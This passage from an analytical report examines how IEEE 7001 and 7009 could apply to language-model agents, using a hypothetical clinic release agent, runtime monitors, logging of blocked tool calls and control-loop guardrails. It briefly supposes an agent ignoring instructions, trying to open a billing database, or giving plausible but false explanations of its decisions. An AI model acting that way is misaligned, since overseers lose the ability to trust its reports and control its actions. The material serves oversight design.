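Runtime verification is more direct, because a monitor checks the system against explicit rules while it runs, such as "stay at least one metre from any wall". In a simulated warehouse that Farrell and colleagues describe, a monitor checked the distance between an overhead robot and a human operator. In another project, on a robot arm for catching space debris, monitors detected faults that the engineers had deliberately introduced. Tests on real equipment also revealed differences between what looked satisfactory in simulation and what the hardware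 could do. However, a monitor can only catch violations of rules that someone thought to write.

Something then has to act on the warning, and in high-risk settings engineers often give this job to a separate system, because a faulty controller may also assess its own condition incorrectly. A *Lorentz Center poster* about a robot for inspecting nuclear facilities describes a rule-based safety function that intervenes when the robot risks violating a safety property, brings it to a safe state and keeps it there. The safety system has to be physically separate from the normal controls. Sakharov describes a similar division in the ATLAS detector at the LHC, where a dedicated safety system can act independently of routine control.

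IEEE's abstract and scope statement for 7009 don't mention such a separation, so these examples illustrate good practice in two demanding fields rather than requirements of the standard. Separation also has drawbacks, since redundant equipment makes a system more complex and a strict safety system can interrupt useful work. Farrell and colleagues warn that developers who handle the constraints badly may get a system that is safe only because it is no longer meaningfully autonomous.

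Designers also need evidence that the fallback works. IEEE's abstract doesn't list what evidence 7009 requires, but ASUMI gives an idea of what a serious effort involves. Its engineers analysed the hazards, assessed the risks and derived safety requirements from them, then tested the drone in a laboratory and in a simulated mine with obstacles, including people. Farrell and colleagues still list stronger evidence for harsh underground conditions as an open problem.

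### The missing scale from weak to strong

The original 2017 plan for 7009 was more ambitious about measurement. In its project request, IEEE promised procedures for "measuring, testing, and certifying" how well a system could fail safely, "on a scale from weak to strong", and instructions for improving systems that did badly. IEEE argued that systems that keep operating after a malfunction can harm people and the environment, so developers and operators needed clear criteria for ending "unsuccessful or compromised operations" safely.

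The scope statement that IEEE published with the standard in 2024 omits the sentence about measurement, certification and improvement but leaves the sentences before and after it unchanged. The index terms don't include a scale, grades or certification. The body of the standard could still include some kind of grading, but IEEE no longer advertises it and seems unlikely to have left out such a prominent feature by accident.

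The entry for 7009 on the AI Standards Hub (2024), a British website that catalogues AI standards, still gives the older, longer scope, which includes the scale, under a 2022 IEEE copyright notice. The notice suggests that IEEE still planned to include the scale in 2022 and dropped it in the last two years of the project. A buyer who relied on the entry might ask a supplier for a fail-safe grade that the supplier has no official way to determine.

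IEEE's scope statement gives no reason for the change, but one obvious difficulty with such a scale is that how safely a system fails depends on where people use it. A drone that drops to the floor fails fairly safely in an empty tunnel and badly in a crowded one, so a single grade would mislead some users. IEEE 7001 partly avoids this problem because its levels mostly describe features, such as a log or a manual, that either exist or don't.

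Showing that a fallback rarely goes wrong also takes many tests. To be 95% confident that its drone's fallback goes wrong less than once in 1,000 uses, a company needs about 3,000 successful tests in a row. A fallback that goes wrong once in 1,000 uses on average would have about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.999<sup>3000</sup> ≈ 0.05). The tests also have to resemble the failures that will happen in real mines, which nobody can fully predict.

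The standard can still be useful without a scale, since a checklist of sound requirements can prevent many bad designs. But as with 7001, a buyer can't tell how good a system is from a statement of conformity alone.

### High and low regulation

*Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* includes two use cases, one from a heavily regulated sector and one from a lightly regulated one. The abstract doesn't name the sectors. The working group presumably wanted both because a general standard has to be useful to companies whose regulators already demand detailed proof of safety and to companies that have never dealt with a safety regulator.

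Two other robots, from the 2026 workshop report, illustrate the difference. Developers of the nuclear inspection robot must satisfy a regulator before they can use it, and their sector limits the use of machine learning. The other robot, a domestic assistant that researchers tested in a house at the University of Hertfordshire, lets users create new behaviours by combining existing ones, so its designers can't examine every behaviour in advance.

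For the nuclear robot, IEEE 7009 would probably duplicate much of what the regulator already requires. It could make more difference for the domestic robot, but a voluntary standard has the least force there because there may be nobody to insist on it.

### The evidence base

The working group published the 7009X Evidence Base, a list of the literature behind its work. Version 2.1 has 505 sources, which Wallace sorts into categories adapted from evidence-based medicine.

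| Category | Kind of information | Sources | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systems | Operational | 6 | 1% |
| Standards | Reference | 44 | 9% |
| Synopses | Summary | 20 | 4% |
| Syntheses | Systematic reviews and surveys | 365 | 72% |
| Studies | Empirical | 70 | 14% |

The large share of reviews is deliberate. A committee can't read every experiment on fault detection, and a good review covers many experiments at once. But reviews lag behind research, sometimes by years, so a list made up mostly of reviews captures settled knowledge better than new technology.

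The list includes Guide 51 and IEC 61508, a major standard for safety-related electronic systems, along with official reports on the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the loss of Air France flight 447. It also includes a well-known spoof systematic review from 2003 that looked for randomised trials of parachutes and found none.

Wallace warns readers against "confusing correlation with causation", since a source's presence on the list doesn't show that it influenced the standard, directly or indirectly. The evidence base was only one of several methods the working group used, and neither the list nor Wallace's introduction represents an official IEEE position.

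The figure of 505 sources also overstates how much was on the list at the time of the ballot. The group produced the first version, with 263 sources, in December 2022, more than five years after the project began, to help members review drafts before the ballot. The last version before voting opened in November 2023 had 322. The other 183 were added later. Some are for an extension of the standard, and others are older works that the group had known about but hadn't listed.

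Farrell and colleagues group 7009 with ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, as "initial guidance". They consider existing standards in general poorly suited to systems that learn, adapt and operate in open environments. Some of these researchers helped to describe the draft of 7009 in 2021, so they probably know the standard well.

### P7009.1 and interventions during operation

P7009.1, an extension of IEEE 7009, deals with autonomous systems already in use. IEEE 7009 covers the design of fail-safe mechanisms, but even a well-designed system may meet conditions its designers never considered. According to IEEE's project page, P7009.1 will define capabilities that provide "a basis for interventions" when a system behaves anomalously. The aim is to keep the risk of harm acceptable.

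These capabilities are meant to work as part of a safety management system, an organisation's regular process for finding hazards, assigning responsibility for them and learning from incidents. Suppose the mine drone makes three unexplained emergency landings in a week and nobody is hurt. The fail-safe design may have worked each time, but the repeated landings suggest that something is wrong. A good safety management system would give someone the authority to ground the drones and find the cause.

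The working group's search terms for P7009.1 fit this reading. They include "near miss", "root cause analysis" and "learn from incident", while the terms for 7009 itself are mostly about failure, detection, risk and recovery. Many of the sources for the extension come from medicine, where hospitals have long experience reporting errors. Wallace describes these search terms as still subject to change, so they show only the direction of the work.

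The project's scope doesn't specify whether a person, an automatic monitor or both should intervene. This matters for fast systems, because a person who needs two minutes to understand an alarm can't prevent a collision that is two seconds away.

P7009.1 has no published requirements yet. Farrell and colleagues still described it as forthcoming in June 2026. IEEE authorized the project in November 2024. If the usual four-year limit applies as it did to P7009, the working group has until the end of 2028 to finish or ask for an extension.

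## Other P7000 standards, certification and adoption

A company that follows IEEE 7001 and 7009 still has to work out whose interests its agent could harm, what to do with personal data and how to look for bias. Other standards in the P7000 series deal with these questions. Most of them describe processes for a company to follow, whereas 7001 describes features that a system either has or lacks.

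### Turning values into requirements

IEEE 7000-2021, *Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design*, gives companies a way to find out what people value and turn it into engineering requirements. According to IEEE (2021), the values should be traceable, so that someone can follow a written link from a value to a design feature and back. The international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), divides the work into five processes. A company could apply them to the release agent roughly like this:

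1. To explore the context, the company describes how the agent will operate and who depends on it. Clinics, for example, need the booking page during opening hours.
2. To elicit and rank values, it asks clinic staff and patients what matters to them. Suppose they care most about not losing appointments.
3. To define requirements, it turns this into a rule that engineers can check, such as no changes to the booking page while clinics are open.
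4. To design around the risks, engineers look for ways the agent could still break the rule. They might make the deployment tool refuse to run during those hours, since the model may ignore an instruction.
5. To manage transparency, the company tells the people it consulted how it dealt with their concerns.

If an engineer later wants to remove the block because it delays urgent fixes, they can see from the written link why it is there. But the quality of the requirements depends on the consultation. If a company consults only its own sales team, the requirements will be traceable but will reflect only that team's values.

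IEEE 7000 applies to all kinds of products and services, including AI. It has one annex on control over AI systems and another on control in "systems of systems", and both sound relevant to agents that operate other software. Both annexes are informative, so a company can ignore them and still conform.

### Privacy, bias, shared definitions and empathy

IEEE 7002-2022, *Standard for Data Privacy Process*, sets requirements for how a company handles the personal data of employees, customers and other outside users. One of its tools is the privacy impact assessment, which a company uses first to find where it needs privacy controls and later to confirm that they are in place (IEEE, 2022). An assessment of the release agent would naturally start with customers' email addresses. A careful assessor would also consider patients' names, since a receptionist might paste one into a bug report and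 the agent might then copy it into its memory file.

IEEE 7003-2024, *Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations*, covers the choice of data for checking bias and the limits within which a company has validated an algorithm, according to IEEE (2025). It also suggests ways to stop users from misreading the output, such as by mistaking a correlation for a cause. The working group's IEEE page describes a "Bias Profile" at the centre of the standard and distinguishes productive from harmful bias. The release agent, for example, should be biased towards urgent bugs but not towards reports in fluent English. The company could test for the language bias by submitting the same bug in good and bad English and comparing how soon the agent fixes each one.

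IEEE 7007-2021, *Ontological Standard for Ethically Driven Robotics and Automation Systems*, requires the least of developers. An ontology here is a set of definitions connected by logical rules. Engineers, ethicists and lawyers can use it as a common vocabulary, although IEEE (2021) warns that they need some formal logic to follow it. The definitions cover norms and ethical principles, data privacy, transparency and accountability, and the handling of ethical violations, according to StandICT.eu's *IEEE 7007 Ontologies for Ethically Driven Robotics and Automation*. The standard is about robots, but an open project, P7007.1, would define the risks of AI software whether or not the software controls a robot.

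IEEE 7014-2024, *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, provides "guidance and actions" for systems that imitate aspects of human empathy (IEEE, 2024). The working group's IEEE page includes systems that identify, respond to or simulate emotions, and lists protecting users from abuse or exploitation as one purpose. An email in which the release agent told a clinic "we know how stressful this morning must have been" could fall within that description. An extension, IEEE 7014.1-2026, covers general-purpose AI that companies market as companions, co-pilots, assistants or agents, according to IEEE (2026). The title of 7014.1 calls it a recommended practice, which makes it less binding than 7014, although IEEE's website lists it under "Active Standard".

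### P7006, an early project on AI agents

In March 2017, long before anyone sold language-model agents, IEEE authorized P7006, a project on AI agents that would work for individuals rather than companies. The authorization form, *Standard for Personal Data Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agent* (2017), describes a personalised AI with "inputs, learning, ethics, rules and values controlled by individuals". DataEthics.eu's *IEEE New Standards Project* explains that the agent would act as the person's proxy when machines make decisions with other machines. For example, if a clinic's software requested a patient's records, the patient's agent might negotiate what to share and on what terms. IEEE cited the EU's data protection law, due to take effect in 2018, as the most pressing reason for the project.

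The drafters expected to finish P7006 in August 2018. IEEE (2019) still listed it as a draft in November 2019, and its authorization was due to expire at the end of 2021. IEEE does not seem to have published it as a standard. IEEE has published a standard on a narrower part of the same idea, 7012-2025, which covers machine-readable privacy terms and appears in IEEE's *PARs Under Development*.

### How the standards fit together

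Suppose the release agent breaks a clinic's booking page. If the company followed 7000, it already knows that clinics fear losing appointments and has requirements meant to prevent that loss. Its work under 7009 should determine how the system detects the failure and limits the damage. The levels it chose under 7001 determine what the clinic and any investigator can find out afterwards.

IEEE 7000 is probably most useful as a way to decide which transparency levels a system needs and how much residual risk is acceptable. A company that has used it can base both decisions on what it heard from the people who would bear the risk. But the standards are separate, so a company can adopt IEEE 7001 without consulting those people.

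### How companies claim conformity

The cheapest way for a company to claim conformity is to declare it itself. It can carry out its own System Transparency Assessment under 7001, and 7002 includes checklists for assessing its own privacy practices. A customer can ask for the evidence, or the company can pay an outside assessor to examine it. Either has less reason than the company to be lenient, but still needs criteria for passing.

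IEEE does not respond to requests to interpret its standards, according to notices that appear at the front of ISO/IEC/IEEE 7000 and in all IEEE standards. If two assessors disagree about whether a manual meets user level 1 of 7001, they have to resolve it themselves.

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, treat standards, assessment procedures and certification as separate layers. A standard sets requirements, and a procedure specifies how to test each one. They class 7001 as a standard, and their examples of published procedures include one for testing image-recognition software but none for transparency. This fits what Schor and colleagues heard from the engineer who couldn't tell whether a system met level 1.

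IEEE has built the missing parts of a certification system for at least one other standard, IEEE 2621, which covers the cybersecurity of medical devices. It recognises test laboratories and lists certified products in a registry, so a buyer of a certified device knows which numbered standard the laboratory tested it against. One laboratory ran two pilot projects before the programme's first results, according to Business Wire's *First Test Facilities and Products Recognized Under New IEEE Cybersecurity Certification Program* (2024).

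### The CertifAIEd programme

IEEE also certifies the ethics of AI products through a programme called CertifAIEd. Its four sets of criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. According to an IEEE guide to the process, the company and IEEE's experts first agree on the scope, then work out the product's ethical risks and which criteria apply. After the product is assessed against those criteria, the company submits a document called a Case for Ethics. An authorized certifier reviews it independently and, if satisfied, issues a certificate and a mark.

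A CertifAIEd mark does not certify conformity with 7001 or 7009. IEEE names neither standard on its product certification page, and says on another page that the criteria come from specifications written for the programme. None of the four categories is fail-safe design. Transparency is a category, and IEEE (2022) has a specification for it, but an IEEE brochure describes these criteria as covering the values in a design and openness about choices made in development and operation. 7001 defines transparency mainly in terms of the causes of a system's actions. A company could be very open about how it designed the release agent and still be unable to explain why the agent deployed a version at 2:14 a.m.

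IEEE can also adapt the criteria to particular applications and industries. That makes sense for a programme covering both toys and credit scoring, but it means two products with the same mark may have met different criteria.

IEEE also offers a cheaper tier with a similar name, in which a licensed assessor gives a product a basic review. The product may then carry the words "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". A new lead assessor pays $999 a year for the licence, and the company pays $499 a year for each listing. IEEE states that these reviews do not meet the requirements for certification, but on the same page it lists as a benefit that the review "proves company dedication to ethical AI". The review proves only that an assessor looked at the product, and a hurried buyer could easily mistake its logo for the certification logo.

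### Known users and legal weight

The clearest named user of the standards or certification is the City of Vienna, which IEEE describes as the first city in the world to earn the CertifAIEd mark. *The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics*, by Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist at the city's utility group, describes how the framework was applied there. Vienna's certification is evidence of demand for an ethics certificate, but not for 7001 or 7009.

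Of the P7000 standards, 7000 has been the most widely adopted. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission adopted it in November 2022 through a fast-track procedure, and Denmark made it a national standard, as the Danish edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) records. A NATO catalogue of technical standards also lists it, repeating the summary from IEEE (2021). *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026), a position paper on engineers who build AI agents, includes 7000 in a list of recognised governance standards. But adoption or listing doesn't oblige any company to use the standard, and a citation doesn't show that anyone has.

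There is even less public evidence that 7001 and 7009 are being used. The assessments that Winfield and colleagues published are of fictional products, a teddy bear and a vacuum cleaner. None of the records above shows a law, a procurement rule or a court relying on either standard. Companies may still be using them, because a company can follow a free standard without announcing it, and contracts between businesses are often private.

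Procurement is probably the easiest way to change this. A separate standard, IEEE 3119-2025, gives government bodies a process for buying AI, which IEEE says is meant to serve the public interest. An agency following such a process could ask every bidder which IEEE 7001 level its system meets for each stakeholder group.

### What conformity would show about harm

Conforming to IEEE 7000 means following a process, and conforming to IEEE 7009 means meeting requirements for fail-safe design. Neither shows how often a company's system hurts people. IEEE acknowledges in its notices that its standards "do not guarantee or ensure safety" and that complying with a standard does not amount to complying with the law.

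The missing rate is especially important for agents. Alenezi argues that engineers have to judge an agent statistically, and that a 94% success rate may be fine for one job and useless for another. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time (0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.36). An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would complete it about 98% of the time. Both agents could have the same manual, log and levels under 7001.

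Comparable disclosure is still useful. A clinic choosing between two scheduling companies could see that one agent's log includes the reasons for decisions and the other's doesn't, and then refuse the second or at least ask why. A good log also helps investigators find the cause of an accident, which can prevent the next one. All this depends on companies publishing their levels for every group, not just claiming to comply.

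The standards could also matter in a negligence lawsuit. Negligence is, roughly, a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm, and courts can treat a technical standard as evidence of what reasonable care involves. A clinic suing over lost appointments could argue that the company ignored IEEE 7009 even though it was free to read. The company would reply that IEEE calls its standards "wholly voluntary" and accepts that there are other ways to do the job. IEEE also tells users in its notices to rely on their own judgment "in the exercise of reasonable care". The clinic's argument would be stronger if most of the company's competitors followed IEEE 7009, but there is little sign of that yet.

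A more basic objection is that nobody seems to have shown that conforming systems do less harm. Schor and colleagues measured designers' opinions of 7001 but not the effects on people who used their products. A convincing study would be hard to do because companies that volunteer for a standard may be more careful anyway, so a lower accident rate among them wouldn't prove that the standard helped. Researchers would need to compare similar systems before and after adoption, which would require many more known adopters.

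The slow pace of the work makes the problem worse. The dates below come from IEEE's pages for the individual standards.

| Standard | Authorized | Published | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7000 | June 2016 | September 2021 | 5.2 |
| 7001 | December 2016 | March 2022 | 5.2 |
| 7002 | December 2016 | April 2022 | 5.4 |
| 7007 | May 2017 | November 2021 | 4.5 |
| 7009 | June 2017 | July 2024 | 7.1 |
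| 7014 | June 2019 | June 2024 | 5.0 |

The bias standard, 7003, also took about seven years to develop, according to Horizon's *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*. IEEE's page gives an authorization date of September 2023, which would imply a much shorter project, but that date is presumably for a renewal. The current 7001 has a ten-year life, so it could stay in force until the end of 2031.

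IEEE can work faster. It approved 7014.1 in February 2026, less than two years after authorizing it, although the drafters had 7014 to build on and were writing recommendations instead of requirements. Even that pace may be slow for agents. If the length of task that agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, it would grow about tenfold in a year.

How much the delay matters depends on what a requirement covers. A 2017 rule that a system must record its commands still makes sense for the release agent, but a detailed 2017 test for whether a robot can explain itself probably doesn't.

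## The case that the standards already cover software agents

On one view, IEEE 7001 and IEEE 7009 already apply to language-model agents, and the remaining work is mostly translating their terms from robotics to software. The case is strong for 7001, which explicitly covers software, and weaker for 7009.

### The argument from scope

IEEE 7001 covers software, including chatbots, and IEEE also includes systems that use machine learning. Winfield and colleagues add that the draft's definitions apply whether a system uses machine learning or more traditional control algorithms.

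The release agent also fits the draft's definition of an autonomous system, because it takes a bug report as input and decides, without needing anyone's approval, whether to deploy the fix tonight.

The standard's scope includes driverless vehicles, which act on the world, as well as chatbots, which in 2021 only talked. It would therefore be odd to exclude the release agent, which talks like a chatbot, on the grounds that it also changes a live system.

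IEEE's scope statement also covers the kinds of harm the release agent can cause, because it includes psychological, economic and reputational harm as well as physical harm. The agent can make a clinic lose a day of bookings or make its staff look incompetent. It could also copy a patient's name from one clinic's bug report into an email to another clinic, which closely resembles IEEE's own example of indirect harm, in which unauthorized people gain access to confidential data.

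Finally, 7001 prescribes properties but leaves the technology open, so a memory chip in a vacuum cleaner and a table in a database could both satisfy a requirement for a dated record of commands. Winfield and colleagues also suggest building transparency requirements into DevOps, the practice of developing and running software as one continuous process, which covers more or less all of the release agent's work.

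IEEE 7001's scope excludes the transparency of one system to another, so the standard wouldn't govern what the release agent disclosed to a clinic's own agent.

### Who has applied 7001 to language models

Several later works treat 7001 as relevant to language models but barely apply it. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Ferdaus, Abdelguerfi and colleagues, 2024) describes P7001 as a transparency framework that includes systems powered by large language models. The paper is a literature review, so it supports the argument that these systems fall within the standard's scope but doesn't show how a particular model would score. It also argues that ethical guidelines in general need refinement for language models, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the existing standards are enough.

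The auditing firm Eticas gives 7001 a more definite role. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) sorts AI risks into ten categories and maps them to 18 outside laws, standards and research frameworks. It places 7001 in its "compliance" tier, alongside the EU's AI Act, because an assessor can check conformity with the standard directly. It links 7001 only to the Transparency and Explainability category as a whole, so an auditor can't tell from the link which of the standard's levels to test for.

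Eticas has developed test methods for five of its categories, but not for transparency. In the worked example, on privacy, Galdon Clavell and colleagues use published benchmark results to examine how often an early version of GPT-4 revealed an email address that someone had placed in its input. The rate was 0% with no prompting, 51% after the model saw one example of such a disclosure, and 84% after three. Fixed thresholds convert these rates into severity scores, and the worst score determines the grade, which was an E. The paper has no comparable procedure for 7001.

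The taxonomy also contains some evidence against the view that 7001 covers agents. It has a separate Agentic AI category for systems that plan, call tools and carry out chains of actions. Its mapping table shows only a weak match between that category and the AI Act, and no link to 7001.

Supporters can reasonably reply that more than one category can apply to the same system. Galdon Clavell and colleagues would assess a CV-screening tool under Transparency and Explainability, among others, and would add Agentic AI for an autonomous vehicle. An audit of the release agent would presumably use both categories, and 7001 would apply through Transparency and Explainability. On this reading, the lack of a link between 7001 and Agentic AI means only that the standard has no requirements aimed at the special risks of agents, and it could still apply to them as it does to any other system.

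Examples of the standard in use are harder to find. The OECD invites users to submit them to its catalogue of AI tools, but the entry for the standard, OECD's *IEEE 7001-2021*, has none. The best way to test the view is therefore to assess a software agent against the standard.

### Translating the robot terms

Most of the robot terms in the July 2021 levels have an obvious counterpart in the release agent.

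| Term for robots | Counterpart in the release agent |
| --- | --- |
| Sensor inputs | Messages the model receives, including bug reports, and the results of tool calls |
| Actuator outputs | Tool calls, such as editing a file, deploying a version or sending an email |
| User commands | The engineers' written instructions, and any order to stop |
| The situation around the robot | The state of the code, the live scheduling system and the clinics' bookings |
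| High-level decisions | Which bug to fix, whether to deploy and whom to tell |
| Visible cues to where the sensors are | A list of the data sources and accounts the agent can read |

The first two rows work well, and in some ways software is easier to record than a robot. A robot's camera captures only part of a room, but an agent's control loop handles every word the model receives and every tool call it makes, so a log can store all of it exactly.

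A model can request a tool call that the permissions then block. A blocked call changes nothing, so it isn't really an actuator output, but an investigator would want to know that the agent had tried to open the billing database. A good adaptation of the logging requirement to software agents would therefore cover both the request and its outcome.

The fourth row is the hardest. A camera can film a robot's surroundings because they are physically near it. The release agent's surroundings are spread over several computers, and the agent has data only on the parts it checks. If it deploys a version and never checks the booking page afterwards, its log will contain nothing about the nine hours the page was down.

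### Assessing the release agent

Suppose the company keeps the log but has taken no other steps towards transparency. The users are the engineers on duty and the clinic staff who report bugs. An STA might look like this, with the levels for the other three groups inferred from the RoboTED and nextVac examples.

| Stakeholder group | Level reached | Evidence | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 0 | The two pages of instructions are for the model; engineers and clinics have no guide | A manual (level 1), an interactive guide (level 2), and functions to answer "why?" (level 3) and "what if?" (level 4) |
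| General public | 0 | The agent writes from the support address and doesn't identify itself as software | A sentence at the top of each email (level 1); a public page on what data the agent reads and stores (level 2) |
| Safety certifiers | 0 | The tests that the agent runs check the scheduling software, not the agent's own decisions | A technical specification and a record of how the company tested the agent (level 1) |
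| Accident investigators | 1 | The log lets an investigator replay what the agent received and did | A dated record of the instructions in force and of any order to stop (level 2) |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 0 | None | A quality-management certificate (level 1) and an ethical risk assessment (level 2) |

The release agent scores lower than RoboTED, a teddy bear, for every group, even though the agent can change a live medical booking system. It still complies with the draft, which requires only level 1 for one group.

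Most of the gaps would take little work to close. Identifying the agent in its emails takes one sentence, which the engineers could build into the email tool so that it appears whatever the model writes. The manual could follow the *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator. IMDA recommends an "info card" that explains what a chatbot can and can't do, how reliable and safe it is, how the company handles users' data, and how to report problems. To meet the August 2021 wording of user level 1, the company would have to add some scenarios, such as what the agent does when a clinic reports a fault at 2 a.m. It would also have to keep the card current, as IMDA advises, because the agent edits its own memory file and may behave differently next month.

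Safety certifiers may benefit most from the system being software. In the nextVac example, level 3 required a simulation of the robot, which someone has to build and which will differ from the real machine. The company could instead give certifiers the real agent, connected to a copy of the scheduling system filled with fictional clinics. The higher certifier levels may be harder to meet, because they can require details of the training data and the company only rents its model.

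The levels for lawyers apply to software agents without adaptation. They concern the company's quality management, risk assessment and record-keeping, which are much the same whether it makes vacuum cleaners or software.

The investigators' result puts the agent at level 1 because the levels are cumulative and the log doesn't record which version of the instructions was in force. The log may already contain the kind of material that level 4 requires, since it includes the model's outputs and models often write out reasons before they call a tool. If the company recorded the version, the agent would reach level 2, but it would stay there unless the log also followed an existing open or industry standard.

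### Features that used to be hard

According to Winfield and colleagues, user levels 3 and 4 were beyond the state of the art in robotics in 2021, although methods were emerging. They note that Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, a program that moved blocks around a simulated table, answered "why did you do that?" questions as early as 1972. The difficulty was explaining the actions of a machine in a less orderly environment.

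For the release agent, an engineer could build a basic version of level 3 in an afternoon. It needs a text box that sends the model the user's question and the log of a run. The answers could cover a single moment or a whole week, and could be simpler for a receptionist than for the engineer on duty. This would partly provide the adaptive explanations of level 5 in the August draft.

For Level 4 questions ("what would you do if...?"), the company could demonstrate the agent's behavior as well as describe it. It could submit an invented bug report to the agent in the copy of the scheduling system, with outgoing email switched off, and show the user what happened. This kind of demonstration would be unacceptable for a care robot if it meant making a patient fall. However, a model can respond differently to the same input, so a single trial doesn't guarantee what the software agent will do next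 time.

An agent can easily appear to provide these functions, but IEEE 7001's definition of transparency also requires the information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the action. A model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its decision, and whether its explanations are usually accurate is a separate empirical question. A false explanation fails the definition whether or not a model can lie, so an assessor doesn't need to settle that question.

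Supporters can cite this as evidence, since the working group required honest explanations before anyone sold such agents. Enforcement is weak, however, because the text box would pass the level 3 check on the day the engineer installed it. In 2021, building a "why?" function for a robot was hard enough to show that the manufacturer had made a serious effort. Having one shows almost nothing about a language-model agent, so it is more useful to test whether the answers are accurate.

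### The same argument for IEEE 7009

The scope of IEEE 7009 doesn't mention software by name, so the argument that it also covers software agents relies on the standard's central concepts. Its index terms include "anomalous behavior", "acceptable risk" and "responsible stakeholder" (IEEE, 2024), and none of these concepts depends on hardware.

Suppose the release agent's memory file contains an old note that a clinic closes on Fridays. The clinic now opens on Fridays, but the agent relies on the note and deploys a risky update on a Friday morning while patients are trying to book. The model, the loop and the tools all worked as designed, but the behaviour was still anomalous, for the same reason as when a robot acts on an inadequate model of its environment.

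The concept of acceptable risk also applies to software agents. If the agent deploys 1,000 versions a year and 1 in 200 breaks a booking page, clinics will suffer five outages a year. If an automatic check detects four of these and restores the old version within a minute, one long outage a year remains. The company and its customers can debate whether that is tolerable, much as a mine operator would with a drone. The automatic check is a fail-safe mechanism in the ordinary sense, although restoring the old version won't undo everything an agent might have done.

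The idea of a responsible stakeholder may be even more useful for agents than for robots. A robot usually has an obvious manufacturer, but the release agent has a model developer, a loop vendor and a company that wrote the instructions, and each could blame the others for the Friday outage. Requiring them to name who is responsible for each fail-safe mechanism would make them settle this beforehand.

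The working group's sources also have roots in software. Wallace took most of the evidence base from a larger collection of literature assembled to inform decisions in industry. The earlier papers Wallace cites on that collection are about evidence-based software engineering, and one is about whether this approach could make software safer. IEEE also describes P7009.1, the planned extension, without mentioning machinery.

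Nothing in the public description of 7009 excludes agents, but that doesn't show that the working group meant to include them. With 7001, a company can point to the word "chatbots", but with 7009 it has to argue from general terms, and a supplier who didn't want to comply could argue that the drafters had only physical systems in mind. Even if the company wins that argument, its engineers still have to find a condition in which a half-finished deployment can safely stop.

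### Who makes the hard choices

The main objection to this approach is that general wording covers agents only if the assessor makes the difficult decisions. The STA above required at least three such decisions. One was to treat the clinic staff as users, so a manual written only for engineers would not have been enough. Another was to count the engineers' instructions as user commands, which kept the log at level 1.

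The third and more serious decision was to give the log level 1, on the assumption that "the situation around" the agent means whatever the agent received. A stricter assessor could also require a record of the live system, including the nine-hour outage, and would give the same log a 0. The agent would then have no level above 0 for any group and would not comply. Competent assessors could disagree about this, and IEEE doesn't answer requests for interpretation.

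Principles can apply to a system before tests for it exist, as happened in Singapore. As Ferdaus and colleagues describe it, the country's AI governance framework sets out 11 principles, including transparency and explainability, that aren't tied to any technology and apply to language models. Singapore also built AI Verify, a software toolkit for testing systems against the principles, but it couldn't test language models at the time of the 2024 review.

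The best reply is that an STS would make the company's choices visible by requiring a reason for each level. The company could not simply copy nextVac's reasons, because nextVac's vacuum cleaner had only a few behaviours and didn't learn. The release agent can write almost any code or email, and its memory changes from one run to the next. By nextVac's reasoning, the company should choose level 4 for investigators. If it chose level 2, it would have to explain why in writing, and a clinic's lawyer could later cite that explanation in court.

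A company can also use its STS to settle questions of interpretation. For instance, the STS could specify that the record for investigators includes the servers' own monitoring data for 24 hours after each deployment. An assessor could easily check this requirement, and a rival company could copy it. If enough companies did the same, their specifications would start to resemble the more detailed standards that the drafters hoped would follow 7001.

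This reply is more convincing when the company is careful, because the company chooses its own levels and writes its own reasons, and the draft sets no minimum for a system that can change live medical software. A clinic can challenge a poor reason only if it sees the STS. A large hospital group could demand a copy before signing a contract, but a clinic with three receptionists probably wouldn't know to ask.

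## The case for adding requirements specific to agents

Another view is that the principles of IEEE 7001 and IEEE 7009 apply to language-model agents, but engineers can't build or test agents to them until someone writes more specific requirements. The assessment of the release agent gives this view some support, because its result depended on whether the log had to cover the live booking system. A one-sentence requirement written for agents could settle that question.

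### The planned variants of IEEE 7001

The planned variants of IEEE 7001 (7001.1, 7001.2 and so on) would each inherit its general definitions, and Winfield and colleagues wrote that the standard would have succeeded if such variants appeared. A variant for agents could define "sensor inputs" to include the result of every tool call, and require the log to record which version of the instructions was in force.

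Nobody seems to have started a variant of IEEE 7001. IEEE lists no active projects for the 7001 working group. There is also no variant among the new projects that IEEE (2026) approved in May and June 2026, or among the new proposals in IEEE's *21-Sep-2026 NesCom Agenda* (2026), the agenda of the committee that reviews project requests. Among other standards in the series, IEEE 7014 already has a published extension, IEEE 7009 has one in progress (P7009.1), and the May and June approvals include P7007.1.

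The plan for field-specific variants may also need changing before it suits agents. The drafters had in mind fields such as healthcare, but the same kind of agent can work in almost any field. A healthcare variant might cover diagnostic software in detail but omit a program that repairs booking pages, even though clinics depend on both.

### Koch's method for turning norms into checks

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a way to write the missing requirements. Koch starts from ISO and NIST documents, including ISO/IEC 42001, on how organisations manage AI, and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The proposal does not start from 7001 or 7009. Koch relied on public summaries of the ISO standards, so the paper's claims about what they leave out are tentative.

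Koch objects that these documents mostly govern organisations, so a company can satisfy one of them while its agent runs with no meaningful controls. Koch therefore wants to turn some norms into runtime guardrails, which allow, deny, delay, escalate or change an action while the agent is working. In a language-model agent, the natural place for a guardrail is in the control loop, after the model requests a tool call and before the tool runs.

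The method has five steps, which Koch illustrates with an agent that buys supplies for a company:

1. Extract the objective from a standard or company policy. For the purchasing agent, one objective is that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders.
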